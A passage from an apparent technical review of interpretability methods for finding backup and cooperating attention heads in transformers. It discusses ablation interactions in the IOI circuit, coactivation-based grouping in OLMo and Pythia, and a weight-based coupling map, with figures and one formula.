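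The size of the interaction also depends on the second prompt. The rankings from corrupting and restoring heads had a correlation of only 0.51 when the second prompt replaced all the names with three unrelated ones. The correlation rose to 0.92 when it only swapped the two names, so interactions had little effect on the ranking in that case. Prompts that differ substantially are therefore better for detecting interactions.

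Removing more heads can do less harm because large groups of heads interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. So a head or group with a large conditional effect isn't necessarily a backup.

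A related method by Aghilar and colleagues (2026) separates redundancy from synergy, in which components achieve more together than separately. *Conditional Co-Ablation* says the method describes how a component's effect depends on which others are missing. This tells researchers more than a single growth score, but they can again test only some of the possible combinations.

#### Heads that are active together

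If a head and its backup respond to the same inputs, it may be possible to find them without ablation. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped heads that tended to focus their attention on the same examples. A head counted as focused when its largest attention weight was above its own median. Xu then ablated one group in each test and compared the damage with that from five random groups of the same size.

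In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, one group contained five of the 16 heads in the first layer. Ablating them raised the loss on repeated sequences by 1.85, about as much as ablating all 16, while ablating random groups of five raised it by 0.60 on average. Ablating groups from natural text in OLMo, and from both kinds of text in Pythia-1B, also did more damage than ablating random groups, though one of the Pythia results was weak. The search wasn't fully automatic, because Xu used labels for known types of head to choose the number of groups and which group to test.

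The method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Ablating a group of 22 heads improved the model's predictions. Based on activity alone, this group would have looked like a circuit, so the ablation step is essential.

In one Pythia test, ablating the group lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu interprets this as later parts of the model repairing the damage. A simpler explanation is that the other logits fell by about the same amount, which would barely change the loss because it depends on the correct token's logit relative to the others. A measure that removes this shared shift, like the one in conditional co-ablation, avoids the confusion.

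Two heads being active together is also weak evidence that one backs up the other. In GPT-2 small, three of the eight heads whose activity most resembled the name movers' were documented backups. Adding all eight to the circuit reduced the completeness gap only from 0.47 to 0.40.

#### Groups found from the weights

A researcher can also group heads without running the model at all. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (not the Wang who led the IOI study), measures how well the directions that one component writes to match those that another reads from. If $W$ is the writer's output matrix and $R$ is the reader's input matrix, the coupling is

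$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 0 if the reader can't pick up anything the writer produces. For random directions in a stream with $d$ dimensions, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$, so it is easy to see which connections are stronger than chance.

Computing the full map, including individual neurons, takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer GPU. One group of heads contains all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers from the IOI circuit. Ablating the group destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated text, so any backups for this ability are either inside the group or too weak to replace it.

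The map shows which components could pass information to each other, but not which ones do so on a given prompt. It is also better suited to finding heads that work in sequence than to finding backups, because a name mover and its backup can both read from the S-inhibition heads and write the same name to the output without either reading what the other writes.
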